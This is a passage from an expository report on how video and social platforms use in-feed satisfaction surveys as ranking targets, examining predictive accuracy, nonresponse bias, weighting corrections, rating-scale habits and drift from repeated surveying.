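In January 2026 Meta described how this works on Reels, Facebook's short-video service. Each day the system picks some viewing sessions at random and asks one question in the feed, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Thousands of viewers answer daily on a scale from 1 to 5. Engineers weight the answers to correct for who was asked and who replied. They then convert each answer to yes or no to reduce noise, and train a small model to predict the probability of a yes for any viewer and video. The value formula uses this probability alongside the predictions of engagement, so videos with a high probability get a modest boost and those with a low one move down. Meta also uses the model earlier, when the system gathers candidate videos.

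This small model mainly uses predictions that the ranking system already makes, along with some information about the user and the video. It learns from the survey answers which combinations of predicted behaviour go with a yes. A long predicted viewing time might count for little by itself but for a lot when the ranking system also predicts a share. This method makes good use of a small number of answers, but a trick that raises predicted engagement can also raise the predicted survey answer, even if it fools no one who fills in the survey.

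Kuaishou, the Chinese short-video app, asks users "Are you satisfied with this video?", but the questionnaire covers only about 1% of interactions. *SAQRec* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) trains a satisfaction model on that 1% and uses it to predict the missing answers. The main recommender then learns from these predictions as well as from clicks, so most of its satisfaction data is predicted rather than reported by users. In a seven-day live test, the method increased viewing time and the ratio of positive to negative feedback.

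Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for preferring questionnaires to likes. A like has no negative counterpart, whereas a questionnaire lets people say no. People may also like a post because others have, but they can't see how others answered a questionnaire. Both are good reasons to treat an answer as better evidence than a like, but engineers sometimes assume much more. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) states in its mathematical setup that questionnaire feedback "directly reflects the user's true satisfaction". A method that starts from this assumption can close the gap between predicted and actual answers, but it cannot detect a gap between those answers and how satisfied users really are.

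At the 2024 workshop on ranking, five of the seven platforms said they used survey models. Cunningham and colleagues report that the choice of question makes a large difference. Several participants said that asking people whether a post makes them angry often gives quite different results from asking whether it would anger others.

Some platforms test different wordings until the answers agree with quality scores they already have. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. A question chosen this way can give a platform a more acceptable reason to demote a post, but because it was chosen to agree with the older scores, that agreement is not evidence that the scores were right. Some researchers instead judge questions by how well the answers predict retention,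 as in *Retentive Relevance* (2025).

### What a correlation of 0.2 is worth

One platform at the workshop said that its models' predictions typically had a correlation of around 0.2 with actual answers, though it could do better in certain cases. Under the r × z rule, a video whose predicted answer is 3 standard deviations above average has an expected answer 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 standard deviations above average. On a five-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of 1, that is 0.6 points. The viewer would still have about a 27% chance of rating the video below average, compared with 4% if the correlation were 0.5. These figures are rough because the rule assumes bell curves, and answers that cluster at 4 and 5 don't follow one.

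A gain of 0.6 points is still worth having, because a feed makes so many choices that small average gains add up. But the gain is in survey answers, and how much the viewer benefits depends on what the model has learned.

A platform could measure the same correlation of 0.2 between a model's predictions and people's survey answers whether or not the model predicts what people value. Suppose the correlation between answers and value is 0.5, and the rest of each answer comes from mood, haste or habit. If the model predicts answers only because it predicts value, its correlation with value is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and the selected video is worth 1.2 standard deviations more than average. If the model predicts only the effects of mood, haste and habit, its correlation with value is zero, and the selected video is no better than average.

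Some people give nearly everything a 5, so a model can predict survey answers fairly well from who is answering, without predicting which videos suit that person. Such a model doesn't help order any one person's feed. To rule this out, engineers would have to test whether the model ranks videos correctly for the same person, but few people answer enough surveys for that. TikTok's engineers had this problem, so they tested whether their models could pick out the videos that a given user had reported, disliked, liked or shared. This is a reasonable substitute, but it doesn't test the models against survey answers.

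Several platforms told the workshop that a model's accuracy also varied with the subject, for example between cats and politics, and that they might need to run extra surveys where it did badly. Random sampling is slow to reveal such errors in rare material. If a platform collects 5,000 answers a day, a kind of video that accounts for one in 10,000 views gets about one answer every two days.

### YouTube: the best video of the week

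YouTube began using a large survey to rank videos in January 2017. Jim McFadden, an engineer on the recommender, told Reuters that the idea came to him after he watched a commencement speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace. He thought the speech was really good, but said "there's nothing really in our data about how much I like this". He also worried that many people felt they had wasted hours each night on sports highlights and comedy clips. By late 2017 YouTube was surveying nearly 10% of its users. In one version, users rated a video from the past week by choosing one of five answers, from "one of the best" to "one of the worst".

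This question avoids two weaknesses of the usual kind. "One of the best" is a much higher bar than "worth your time", so it can distinguish a favourite from a video that was merely pleasant. Viewers also answer it some days after watching, when they are less likely to respond on impulse. However, YouTube added the survey without replacing its system's chief goal, which, according to Reuters, was still to maximise viewing time.

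By 2021 YouTube was describing a measure called "valued watchtime", which counts the time viewers spend on a video only if they rate it four or five stars out of five. A model predicts the ratings of viewers who weren't asked, and YouTube checks its predictions against real answers kept out of the training data. If both are watched in full, a forty-minute video with four stars contributes forty minutes, while a three-minute video with five stars contributes three. Among videos rated four or five, long ones therefore keep the advantage they have under plain viewing time. The rating requirement may also exclude few videos, if YouTube's viewers are as generous with fours and fives as other platforms' users.

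YouTube's executives also acknowledged that the satisfaction measure doesn't reliably demote false videos. Goodrow told Reuters that the company would love the measure to push down videos claiming that nobody had landed on the moon, "but people will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things". If a viewer says that such a video was among the best of the week, the system will recommend it and similar videos more widely.

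In 2021 YouTube said its surveys showed that misinformation and other "borderline" videos satisfied only a very small portion of viewers. A personalised model can still identify those viewers and recommend the videos to them, so YouTube doesn't rely on the surveys alone. Human evaluators judge how accurate and trustworthy videos are, a model extends their judgements to the rest of the site, and the system demotes whatever the model classifies as borderline. After YouTube introduced these demotions in 2019, Americans' viewing of recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70%. The satisfied viewers' survey responses were presumably accurate, but YouTube decided that their satisfaction should not decide whether the videos were recommended.

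### TikTok: a survey for finding bad videos

TikTok uses its surveys mainly to avoid showing people things they dislike. As Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) explain in *USM*, the app runs two of them in its main feed. One asks whether users liked a video they recently watched, with three possible answers. The other asks whether a video is suitable for TikTok, and anyone who says "no" or "only for 18+" then chooses a reason, such as that it is sexually suggestive, hateful, violent or uninteresting. A model estimates the probability that a user would choose each of these options. The score of a video is then

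final score = w₁ × p(survey answer 1) + … + wₙ × p(survey answer n) + other scores

where the other scores come from predictions of likes, follows and so on. For the satisfaction survey, the model predicts the answer "I don't like it", so that weight is presumably negative. To take an invented case, one video scores 0.50 on engagement with a 20% chance of "I don't like it", and another scores 0.45 with a 5% chance. With a weight of −0.5 on that answer, the totals are 0.40 and 0.425, and the second video moves ahead.

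After TikTok launched the model, user reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and the share of survey answers calling a video inappropriate by 2.06%. If these are relative changes, an "inappropriate" share of 2% would fall to about 1.96%. In a separate test, a version that corrected for nonresponse reduced the share of "inappropriate" answers by 3.53%. One improvement to the model's design also raised long-term retention by 0.01%.

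The falls in reports and dislikes are the most informative of these results. The drop in bad survey answers shows that the feed got better at what it was trained on, but users report and dislike videos whether or not they see a survey, so the improvement extended at least a little beyond the target. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may answer at random. If people do this equally often for good and bad videos, it would mostly waste data, because it would pull all the predictions towards the middle without changing their order.

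### Meta: videos that match people's interests

Meta gives the most detail about accuracy. Before it built the new model, it inferred people's interests from simple rules. In its surveys, people agreed that only 48.3% of the videos these rules picked out matched their interests. The new model raised this share, called precision, to 63.2%. It also raised recall, the share of all real matches that the method finds, from 45.4% to 66.1%, and overall accuracy from 59.5% to 71.5%.

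Together, these three figures imply that about 39% of the videos in the test really matched the viewer's interests. We can use this share to work out what each method would do with 1,000 videos, about 393 of which would be matches.

| | Old rules | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Picked out as a match | 369 | 411 |
| Of these, really a match | 178 | 260 |
| Of these, not a match | 191 | 151 |
| Real matches missed | 215 | 133 |

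The old rules were slightly less accurate than always predicting that a video did not match the user's interests, which would have been right about 61% of the time. The table implies a correlation between prediction and answer of about 0.14 for the rules and 0.41 for the new model. The model's correlation is higher than the 0.2 that another platform reported to the workshop, although the two figures concern different questions and perhaps different kinds of prediction. Even so, more than a third of the videos that the model predicts will match do not.

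In a live test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta also says retention improved but gives no figure. It reports that people saw more high-quality niche videos and fewer generic popular ones. Besbes and colleagues' model of popular filler would predict the opposite for a target based on clicks.

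Engagement may have risen because people engage more with videos that suit them, in which case the survey target and the engagement target largely agree, at least at this level of optimization pressure. It may instead have risen because the survey model is built largely from engagement predictions and gives them extra influence on the ranking. Survey ratings also improved, which favours the first explanation, but they are not an independent check if Meta measured them with the same question it had trained the model on. A question that the model had never been trained on would be a better test.

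Kuaishou, TikTok and Meta reported all of these results themselves and chose which tests to publish. They probably would not have published a test in which a survey model made things worse.

### An independent test on Twitter

Academics have compared engagement ranking with stated preferences without a platform's help. Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues released their study as a preprint in 2023 and published it in 2025 as *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them, while hiding the page so they couldn't read it yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets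 from the accounts the participant followed.

Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order. They said what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, whether it was political, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter. They could take part once in each of four rounds. Removing anyone who failed an attention check left the researchers with 1,730 completed surveys from 806 people. Immorlica and colleagues used these data to check their model of tricks.

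The table shows how the tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations (SD).

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
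| Readers' feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Milli and colleagues had predicted most of this. However, they had expected the engagement ranking to make readers happier and less angry, and it made them happier and angrier. They got similar results when they also had GPT-4 label the tweets.

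The effect sizes are in standard deviations of participants' averages across about ten tweets. These averages vary less than single tweets do, so a difference of 0.24 SD is smaller here than it would be between individual tweets. The researchers also counted every non-political tweet as having no partisanship and no hostility, so some of the increase may come from the ranking showing more political tweets rather than choosing more partisan or hostile ones.

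Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement ranking chose. But in politics, the ranking chose angrier tweets, and people wanted them less. Epstein and colleagues' audit in late 2024 compared the ranking with people's basic values instead of their opinions of particular tweets, and also found a mismatch.

The researchers then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They scored each of a person's twenty or so tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness.

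But nearly all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People apparently dislike hostility mainly when it is aimed at their own side. Readers' feelings about either side after reading also did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

This casts doubt on the idea that engagement brings out people's prejudices and reflection corrects them. Milli and colleagues contrast their results with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to posts from their own racial or religious group. People may endorse their preference for their own political side on reflection, in which case ranking by a survey target will satisfy that preference.

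Changing how ties are broken may be a simple remedy. When the researchers favoured tweets without hostility towards the other side, instead of breaking ties at random, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. As with YouTube's hoax videos, this remedy adds a judgement that is not in the users' answers.

The simulation also differs from a real survey-ranked feed in ways that could make the effects larger or smaller. It used people's actual answers instead of predictions, but it could choose only from about twenty tweets. Twitter had already selected half of those for engagement, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. Keeping the best half of a pool raises the average answer by about 0.8 standard deviations. Picking the top 1% of a large stock, using predictions that have a correlation of 0.2 with the answers, would raise it by about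 0.5 if answers followed a bell curve. A real platform might therefore get about two thirds of the simulation's improvement in answers, even with poor predictions.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and answering questions about twenty tweets in half an hour is tiring. More importantly for Goodhart's law, the feed never existed, so no one had any reason to write tweets for it. The results show which tweets a ranking based on stated preferences would select from those written under engagement ranking. If Twitter had switched to that ranking, people would have started trying to write tweets that others say they want to see.

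### Every question is about an item

Meta asks users whether a video matches their interests, TikTok asks whether they liked it or found it unsuitable, Kuaishou asks whether they are satisfied with it, and YouTube asks how it compares with the other videos they watched that week. None of these questions measures how satisfied people are with their lives. Milli and colleagues asked people what they want to see "when you use Twitter", which takes using Twitter for granted. Someone who wishes they had never opened an account could truthfully answer "yes" for every tweet.

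The gap is widest when the harm comes from the total amount watched. A person who watches sixty short videos at bedtime may enjoy each one, rate it 5, and be exhausted at work the next day. No single video caused the problem, so no item-level survey would detect it, and a model trained on that person's answers would recommend more such videos.

A practical reason for platforms to ask about individual items is that a value formula needs a number for each item, which an answer about one video provides. If a platform instead asked people once a month how satisfied they were with their lives, and a typical user saw 100 items a day, each answer would follow about 3,000 items, along with everything else that had happened to the person that month. The platform couldn't tell from the answer which items had raised or lowered the person's satisfaction. If the effects were as small as those platforms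 have measured, a model would have almost nothing to learn from.

One platform at the 2024 workshop suggested asking about a whole session as a middle course. YouTube ran such a survey in 2023, asking users which problems they had noticed on their home page that day, such as too many clickbait videos or too few videos from new channels. Each answer still has to be divided among dozens of videos, but that is much easier than dividing it among thousands. Users asked about the whole evening could also report that sixty videos had been too many.

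## How does response bias distort a survey target?

Surveys in a feed are optional, and few people answer them. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues reported in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (2020) that users of one of Google's large recommenders answered roughly 2% of the surveys they saw. A model can safely fill in the other 98% only if the people who ignored the survey would have answered much like those who replied. Response bias is the error that arises when the two groups would answer differently, or when people misreport what they think. Platforms can reduce this bias, but they usually can't tell how much remains.

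### Satisfied users answer more often

Google's survey asked people to rate an item they had recently viewed, and response rates rose with ratings. Christakopoulou and colleagues don't explain how they assigned ratings to unanswered surveys. They may have compared groups of similar users or items. If so, their result shows that more satisfied groups answer more often, but it is weaker evidence that, of two people who have just watched the same video, the more satisfied one is more likely to answer.

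Suppose a platform surveys 10,000 users, half of whom are satisfied and half dissatisfied. If 3% of the satisfied users and 1% of the dissatisfied users answer, the platform receives 150 satisfied answers and 50 dissatisfied ones. It would conclude that 75% of its users are satisfied.

The order of videos in a feed matters more than their exact percentages, and this error preserves the order if it affects every video equally. With the same response rates, a video that satisfies 80% of its viewers would score 92%, and one that satisfies 90% would score 96%. The second video still ranks higher, but the gap shrinks from ten points to four, so the survey has less influence when a value formula adds its score to predictions of clicks.

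Response bias can put videos in the wrong order when the size of the error varies between them. Suppose a lecture satisfies 60% of its viewers, and satisfied and dissatisfied viewers are equally likely to answer the survey. The lecture scores 60%. A comedy clip satisfies only 50% of its viewers, but the satisfied ones are three times as likely to answer as the rest, so it scores 75% and ranks above the lecture.

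### Weighting the answers

The usual remedy is inverse propensity weighting, which weights each answer by one over the estimated chance that the person would respond. In the example, each satisfied answer stands for about 33 people (1/0.03) and each dissatisfied answer for 100 (1/0.01). The 150 satisfied answers then represent 5,000 people, and so do the 50 dissatisfied ones, which restores the true figure of 50%. Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a quarter of the respondents now carry half of the weight. The 200 weighted answers are about as informative as 150 from a random sample.

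A platform has to estimate how likely each user is to answer a given survey. Google's engineers did this with a neural network that has two branches, or "heads". Both use the same information about the user, item and context, such as the device and time of day. One head learns from answered surveys to predict the rating, and the other learns from all the surveys shown to predict whether the user will answer. When the rating head is trained, each answer's weight is one divided by the other head's predicted chance of a response.

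So few surveys are answered that the response head learned poorly from the raw data. The engineers trained it on equal numbers of answered and unanswered surveys, then scaled its predictions back to the real response rate.

Very small predicted chances of answering can also give one person's answer too much weight. An answer from someone with a predicted 0.1% chance counts for 1,000 people. To prevent this, Google's engineers "clip" the weights by raising any predicted chance below the 25th percentile to that percentile and lowering any above the 75th percentile to that one. If those percentiles were 1% and 3%, every weight would lie between about 33 and 100. Clipping makes the results more stable but leaves some of the bias, particularly for the people least likely to answer.

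TikTok uses much the same method. Yu and colleagues describe a "survey-submit model" with a separate head for each type of survey. One of its most important inputs is the number of surveys a user has already submitted. TikTok also weights the answers it uses to judge its experiments. In one set of tests, the share of answers calling a video sexually suggestive fell by 1.44% without weighting and by 3.9% with it. This suggests that the change being tested helped reluctant respondents more than eager ones. But TikTok used the survey-submit model both to train the ranking and to judge the result, so a mistake in that model would affect both.

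Google's live test grouped users by how often they had answered surveys. Weighting reduced "unsatisfying engagement" in almost every group, with larger reductions among people who seldom answered. Unsatisfying engagement rose slightly among the most frequent respondents, who answered between 2.6% and 4.8% of their surveys. This is roughly what one would expect if weighting gave rare respondents more influence on the model and frequent respondents less.

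On TikTok, the correction helped most with the quarter of surveys that had the lowest predicted chance of being answered. Given one "I don't like it" and one other answer from this quarter, the uncorrected model gave the dislike the higher score 71% of the time, and the corrected model did so 85.5% of the time. The test could use only surveys that people had answered, so it doesn't directly show how well the correction works for people who never answer.

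### When the weights don't help

Weighting works only if the model's inputs predict who is satisfied. Suppose that in the example they don't predict this at all. The model then correctly predicts that 2% of people will answer and gives every answer a weight of 50. The apparent share of satisfied users stays at 75%.

A more realistic model would have partial information. Suppose its data include whether each viewer finished the video, and that 80% of satisfied viewers did, compared with 20% of the others.

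| What the model knows about each person | Predicted chance of answering | Estimated share satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to satisfaction | 2% for everyone | 75% |
| Whether they finished the video | 2.6% if they did, 1.4% if not | 68% |
| Whether they were satisfied | 3% if they were, 1% if not | 50% |

Accounting for who finished removes less than a third of the error, even though the predicted response probabilities in every row are exactly right for the groups the model can distinguish. Engineers can therefore verify that a model predicts responses accurately and still have a badly biased estimate of satisfaction. To remove the bias completely, the model would need each user's satisfaction as an input, which is what the survey was meant to measure.

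Researchers can sometimes measure the bias that remains after weighting. In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues linked a labour market survey to administrative records covering the whole population, and found that participants and nonparticipants had very different outcomes, even after correcting for observable characteristics. Platforms may be able to correct for nonresponse better, because they know far more about their users' behaviour than most survey researchers know about their samples, but they have no administrative record of satisfaction to check the results against.

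Weighting may even make an estimate worse. In *How many federal employees are not satisfied?*, Auerbach (2025) examined an annual survey of more than 1.7 million US federal employees. About a third of those eligible responded in 2022, and 31% of respondents were not satisfied with their organisation. Weighting by agency, age, sex, location and other characteristics raised the estimate to 34%.

The timing of the answers suggested a much lower figure. On the day the survey opened, just under 35% of respondents were not satisfied, but when it closed six weeks later, the share had fallen to just under 27%. This could happen if dissatisfied employees answered sooner, leaving fewer to answer later. Auerbach estimates that only about 20% of all employees were not satisfied, and that these employees were twice as likely as satisfied ones to respond on any given day.

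If Auerbach's result is right, the standard weighting moved the estimate in the wrong direction. His method assumes that the relative eagerness of the two groups to respond doesn't change abruptly during the survey, and nobody has the missing answers that could confirm the result. The result also suggests that a platform can't assume satisfied people are always more eager to respond, even though they apparently were at Google.

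Other researchers look for different signs of reluctance. *Conclusions Regarding Cross-Group Differences in Happiness Depend on Difficulty of Reaching Respondents* (Heffetz and Rabin, 2013) uses the number of calls interviewers made before reaching someone. Women were happier than men among people who were easy to reach, but men were happier among those who were hard to reach. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) uses respondents' ratings of the interview. All these methods use less willing respondents as a guide to people who never respond, which requires more extrapolation when 98% of surveys go unanswered.

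### Raising the score by changing who answers

Suppose the platform in the example changes its feed and halves the response rate of dissatisfied users, from 1% to 0.5%. It now receives 150 satisfied answers and 25 dissatisfied ones. The score rises from 75% to about 86%, although nobody is happier.

This substitution doesn't require anyone to cheat. The new feed may make dissatisfied people leave before the survey appears. A company that keeps whichever changes raise the score will keep changes like this one along with real improvements. The survey itself can also affect who answers. *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel* (Kostadintcheva, Kuha and Sturgis, 2025) found that panel members were less likely to respond to an invitation if their previous surveys had been longer or less enjoyable.

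Much smaller shifts would be enough to mislead a company. In the example, if dissatisfied users' response rate fell from 1% to 0.98%, the score would rise by 0.5%, the same as the rise in top satisfaction ratings after Facebook's 2018 ranking change.

Random assignment makes the people who receive the old and new feeds alike on average, but it does not remove this error, because the feed can still influence which of them answer. Yildiz, Safyan and Harper (2019), in *User Sentiment as a Success Metric*, demonstrated this at Google with simulated experiments on 10,000 users. Each simulated user had two traits that affected both satisfaction and willingness to answer. The new version of the product had no effect on satisfaction, but it made people with one of the traits, who tended to be more satisfied, more likely to respond. The response rate was 15% with the new version and 9% with the old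 one, and respondents with the new version appeared 7 percentage points more satisfied.

Yildiz and colleagues then tried to correct the error, first with full knowledge of the two traits and then with only distorted measurements of them. The table gives the errors in percentage points. The average error shows whether a method is biased over many experiments, and the typical error (the median, ignoring direction) shows how far off a single experiment tends to be.

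| Method | Average error, traits known | Typical error, traits known | Average error, traits distorted | Typical error, traits distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 5.7 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Predicting the missing answers | 0.1 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 10 |
| Adversarial balancing | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Weighting removed little of the error even when the traits were known, though in theory it should work in that case. Predicting the missing answers from the traits was almost perfect on average but very unreliable in any one experiment. Adversarial balancing, which adjusts the weights until a classifier can barely distinguish respondents from the whole group, did best overall. Its remaining error of about 3 points would still be much larger than most of the effects that platforms have measured.

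The effect was easier to estimate when Yildiz and colleagues looked only at people who had received the new version and responded. For this group, a simple regression controlling for the traits had an average error of 0.8 points, or 2.6 points with the distorted measurements. A company could use such a result as evidence about its respondents, but it still wouldn't know how the change had affected everyone else.

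A difference in response rates between the two groups is a useful warning sign of response bias, but equal rates don't rule it out. If satisfied users' response rate rose from 3% to 3.5% while other users' fell from 1% to 0.5%, the platform would still receive 200 answers, but the score would rise to 87.5%. Response bias can also hide a real change. Even Facebook's survey of 100,000 people, which found no effect on wellbeing, could have missed one if the new ranking affected who answered.

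### What people say when they do answer

Even if everyone answered, the wording of the question would influence the result. According to Cunningham and colleagues, "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" often get different answers. The questions are about different things, so the difference needn't be an error, but a company makes one if it treats the answers to either question as a measure of general satisfaction.

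People may also give the answer that makes them look good, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. Someone who enjoyed a video of celebrity gossip might not want to admit that it was worth their time. Researchers have long used indirect questions to get around problems like this, such as asking whether a post would make other people angry. This spares respondents an awkward admission, but they may report a poor guess about strangers instead of their own reaction.

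Response bias is hard to separate from the considered judgement that surveys are meant to capture. Two viewers may both say that a gossip video was a waste of time, one because they regret watching it and the other because that seems the respectable answer. A feed ranked by survey responses would show both of them less gossip, which would please only the first viewer.

Companies commonly convert a five-point scale into a yes or no by counting both 4 and 5 as "yes". When scores cluster at 4 and 5, this discards much of the remaining variation. For example, a documentary that half its viewers rate 5 and 40% rate 4 would get the same 90% score as a quiz show that 10% rate 5 and 80% rate 4.

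YouTube has used a survey scale that spreads out the favourable answers: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". Dull videos and disgusting ones both fall under "not good", so this scale would be a poor choice for a platform like TikTok that is trying to identify bad videos.

### One person's 4 and another's 5

Some people habitually choose high numbers on a survey scale, while others favor low numbers, the ends of the scale, or the middle. These habits, which psychologists call response styles, make it hard to tell whether two people who give different numbers feel differently.

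In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) measured these habits with questions that should have the same answer for everyone. They asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, the darkness of a circle, the curviness of a line and the size of a region on an invented continent. They also had people rate imaginary situations, such as having a particular level of memory. Their main sample, 3,358 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, was not representative of the American population.

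People who gave higher numbers to the shapes also gave slightly higher numbers to their own lives (a correlation of 0.12). The correlation was 0.39 for the imaginary situations, but that may be inflated because the instructions told people to imagine everything else in their lives stayed the same. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three fifths of the variation in how people use the scale comes from habits that apply to all kinds of question. After a median of seven weeks, nearly 90% of the variation in how widely people spread their answers had persisted, and so had about half of the variation in how high they tended to rate.

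Adjusting for these habits barely changed the links between life satisfaction and characteristics such as age and income, but it did change several of the links with anxiety. Removing both random error and differences in scale use reduced the measured inequality in wellbeing, expressed as a variance, by more than half.

A person's habit of rating everything high needn't affect the order of videos in their own feed. But a model learns from many people's ratings. If generous raters mostly watch cookery and severe raters mostly watch chess, the model may score cookery too high, even for someone who watches both. Subtracting each person's average rating would reduce this error but could create another, because someone who rates everything high may have been shown better videos.

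People who use a wider range of the rating scale also have more influence over the target. Suppose one viewer uses the whole scale from 0 to 100 and another uses only 60 to 80. If a change pleases the first viewer as much as it displeases the second, the first rating might rise by 10 points and the second fall by 2. The average would then rise by 4 points, even though the two reactions were equally strong. Random assignment makes rating habits similar in both groups of an experiment, but it doesn't remove this unequal influence within each group.

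Economists disagree about whether averaging such answers is valid. "Pretty happy" ranks above "not too happy", but the answers don't show how much happier one person is than another. The following example uses invented answers from users of two feeds.

| Answer | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Not too happy | 10% | 25% |
| Pretty happy | 80% | 45% |
| Very happy | 10% | 30% |

If the answers count as 1, 2 and 3, feed B has the higher average, 2.05 to 2.00. If the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is three times as large as the next one, the answers count as 1, 4 and 5, and feed A has the higher average, 3.80 to 3.55. We can't tell from the survey alone which numbers are right.

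Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, argue that ranking two groups' average happiness from answers on such scales requires either further assumptions or conditions that are unlikely ever to hold. They reversed the standard results in nine prominent areas of happiness research by transforming the scale in ways they considered plausible. They also report that statistical tests consistently rejected the assumption that different groups translate their feelings into answers in the same way.

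Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) reply in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* that whether a result can be reversed in principle matters less than how strangely people would have to use the scale to reverse it. In their experiments, many people treated the steps on the scale as equal or nearly equal, and extreme departures were rare. They then reproduced 73 economics papers on wellbeing, with more than 28,000 estimates. They could reverse the direction of about 60% of the results by allowing any stretching of the scale that kept the answers in order, and about 25% by allowing only as much stretching as their experiments made plausible.

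Highly significant results mostly survived, but barely significant ones were very fragile. Facebook's results on satisfaction in 2018 were barely significant, so they may be fragile too. Results from natural experiments were harder to reverse, which is encouraging for platforms because they can run real experiments. Platforms could also compare medians, which don't depend on the size of the steps between answers. But when most answers are 4 or 5, the median rarely changes.

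The relative sizes of effects were much less reliable than their directions. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that estimates of how much extra income would make up for being unemployed varied substantially under plausible assumptions about the scale. Engineers who put survey predictions into a value formula face a similar problem, because they must decide how many predicted clicks a better survey answer is worth. The assumption that the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 4 to 5 can determine which video comes first.

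## What happens to survey scores when people are asked repeatedly?

A company that makes a survey score its target has to repeat the survey, often for years. The score can then rise or fall even if nobody's experience changes, a problem known as repeated-measure drift. It has four main causes. Answering one survey can change how people answer the next (panel conditioning). First answers can be unusually high (initial elevation). People can start judging by different standards, so they score the same experience differently. And the pool of respondents changes as users leave and join.

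Most of the evidence comes from household surveys and psychology experiments, so the effects may not be the same size for a one-tap question in a feed.

### Practice changes the answers

A panel is a group of people whom researchers survey repeatedly. In a large German panel that began in 1984, average life satisfaction dropped sharply over the first few rounds. Either Germans were becoming less satisfied, or the panel members were answering differently with practice.

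*A Test Based on Panel Refreshments for Panel Conditioning in Stated Utility* (Van Landeghem, 2014) compared newcomers with experienced members in the same year, using the German panel and a similar Swiss one. Both had added fresh random samples over the years. Everyone rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. After adjustments for age, work, education and marital status, newcomers scored higher in every comparison, by between 0.18 and 0.76 points.

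The next table shows how the gap shrinks with practice. Each figure is how many points higher people at that interview scored than those who had answered at least six times.

| Interview | West Germany | East Germany | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 2nd | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 3rd | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| 4th | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 5th | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

In West Germany, less than a quarter of the decline in scores came between the first and second interviews, compared with more than half in Switzerland. Discarding everyone's first answer would therefore leave most of the West German decline in place. The Swiss panel added the question only in its second year, when members already had some practice with surveys, and Van Landeghem suggests this may explain the smaller effect there.

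A British panel comes closer to an experiment. To spread the work, its organisers randomly split the sample into 24 groups and started one each month from January 2009, so in 2010 half of the groups were answering for the first time and half for the second. Van Landeghem (2019), in *Stable Traits but Unstable Measures?*, followed about 12,000 people who took part in all five rounds. Each extra interview was associated with lower life satisfaction. Three of the four drops were statistically significant, each between 0.03 and 0.04 standard deviations, and the drops total at least 0.11 standard deviations.

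Ignoring this effect would have produced false trends. When Van Landeghem compared people who had answered the survey equally often, their satisfaction with life, health, income and leisure barely changed from one year to the next. He found significant changes between years in all four measures when he pooled everybody, as a company tracking an average might.

Van Landeghem notes that researchers using an Australian panel could not confirm the effect. Average life satisfaction there fell by only 0.15 points over ten interviews, and no consistent decline remained after they accounted for age, circumstances and dropout. But the answers became less spread out, and the share of people choosing 10 out of 10 fell from about 19% at the first interview to about 10% at the tenth. A platform that tracked the share of users giving the top rating, as Facebook did in 2018, could see that share halve while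 the average hardly changed.

Nobody is sure why practice has this effect. Experienced respondents may consider more aspects of their lives before answering. They may also trust an interviewer enough to admit dissatisfaction, but that can't explain much of the British result, because respondents there filled in their answers on their own.

Surveys can also change what people do. Van Landeghem cites a study in which detailed questions about spending and needs in retirement led people to save less. On a video platform, asking viewers whether the last clip was worth their time might prompt some of them to close the app. The survey would then change the behaviour it was meant to assess, quite possibly for the better.

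### Are first answers too high?

Psychologists have noticed for decades that people report fewer symptoms and less distress the second time they answer a survey. *Initial elevation bias in subjective reports* (Shrout, Stadler and colleagues, 2017) argues that the first answers are too high. The usual explanation had been that later answers were too low.

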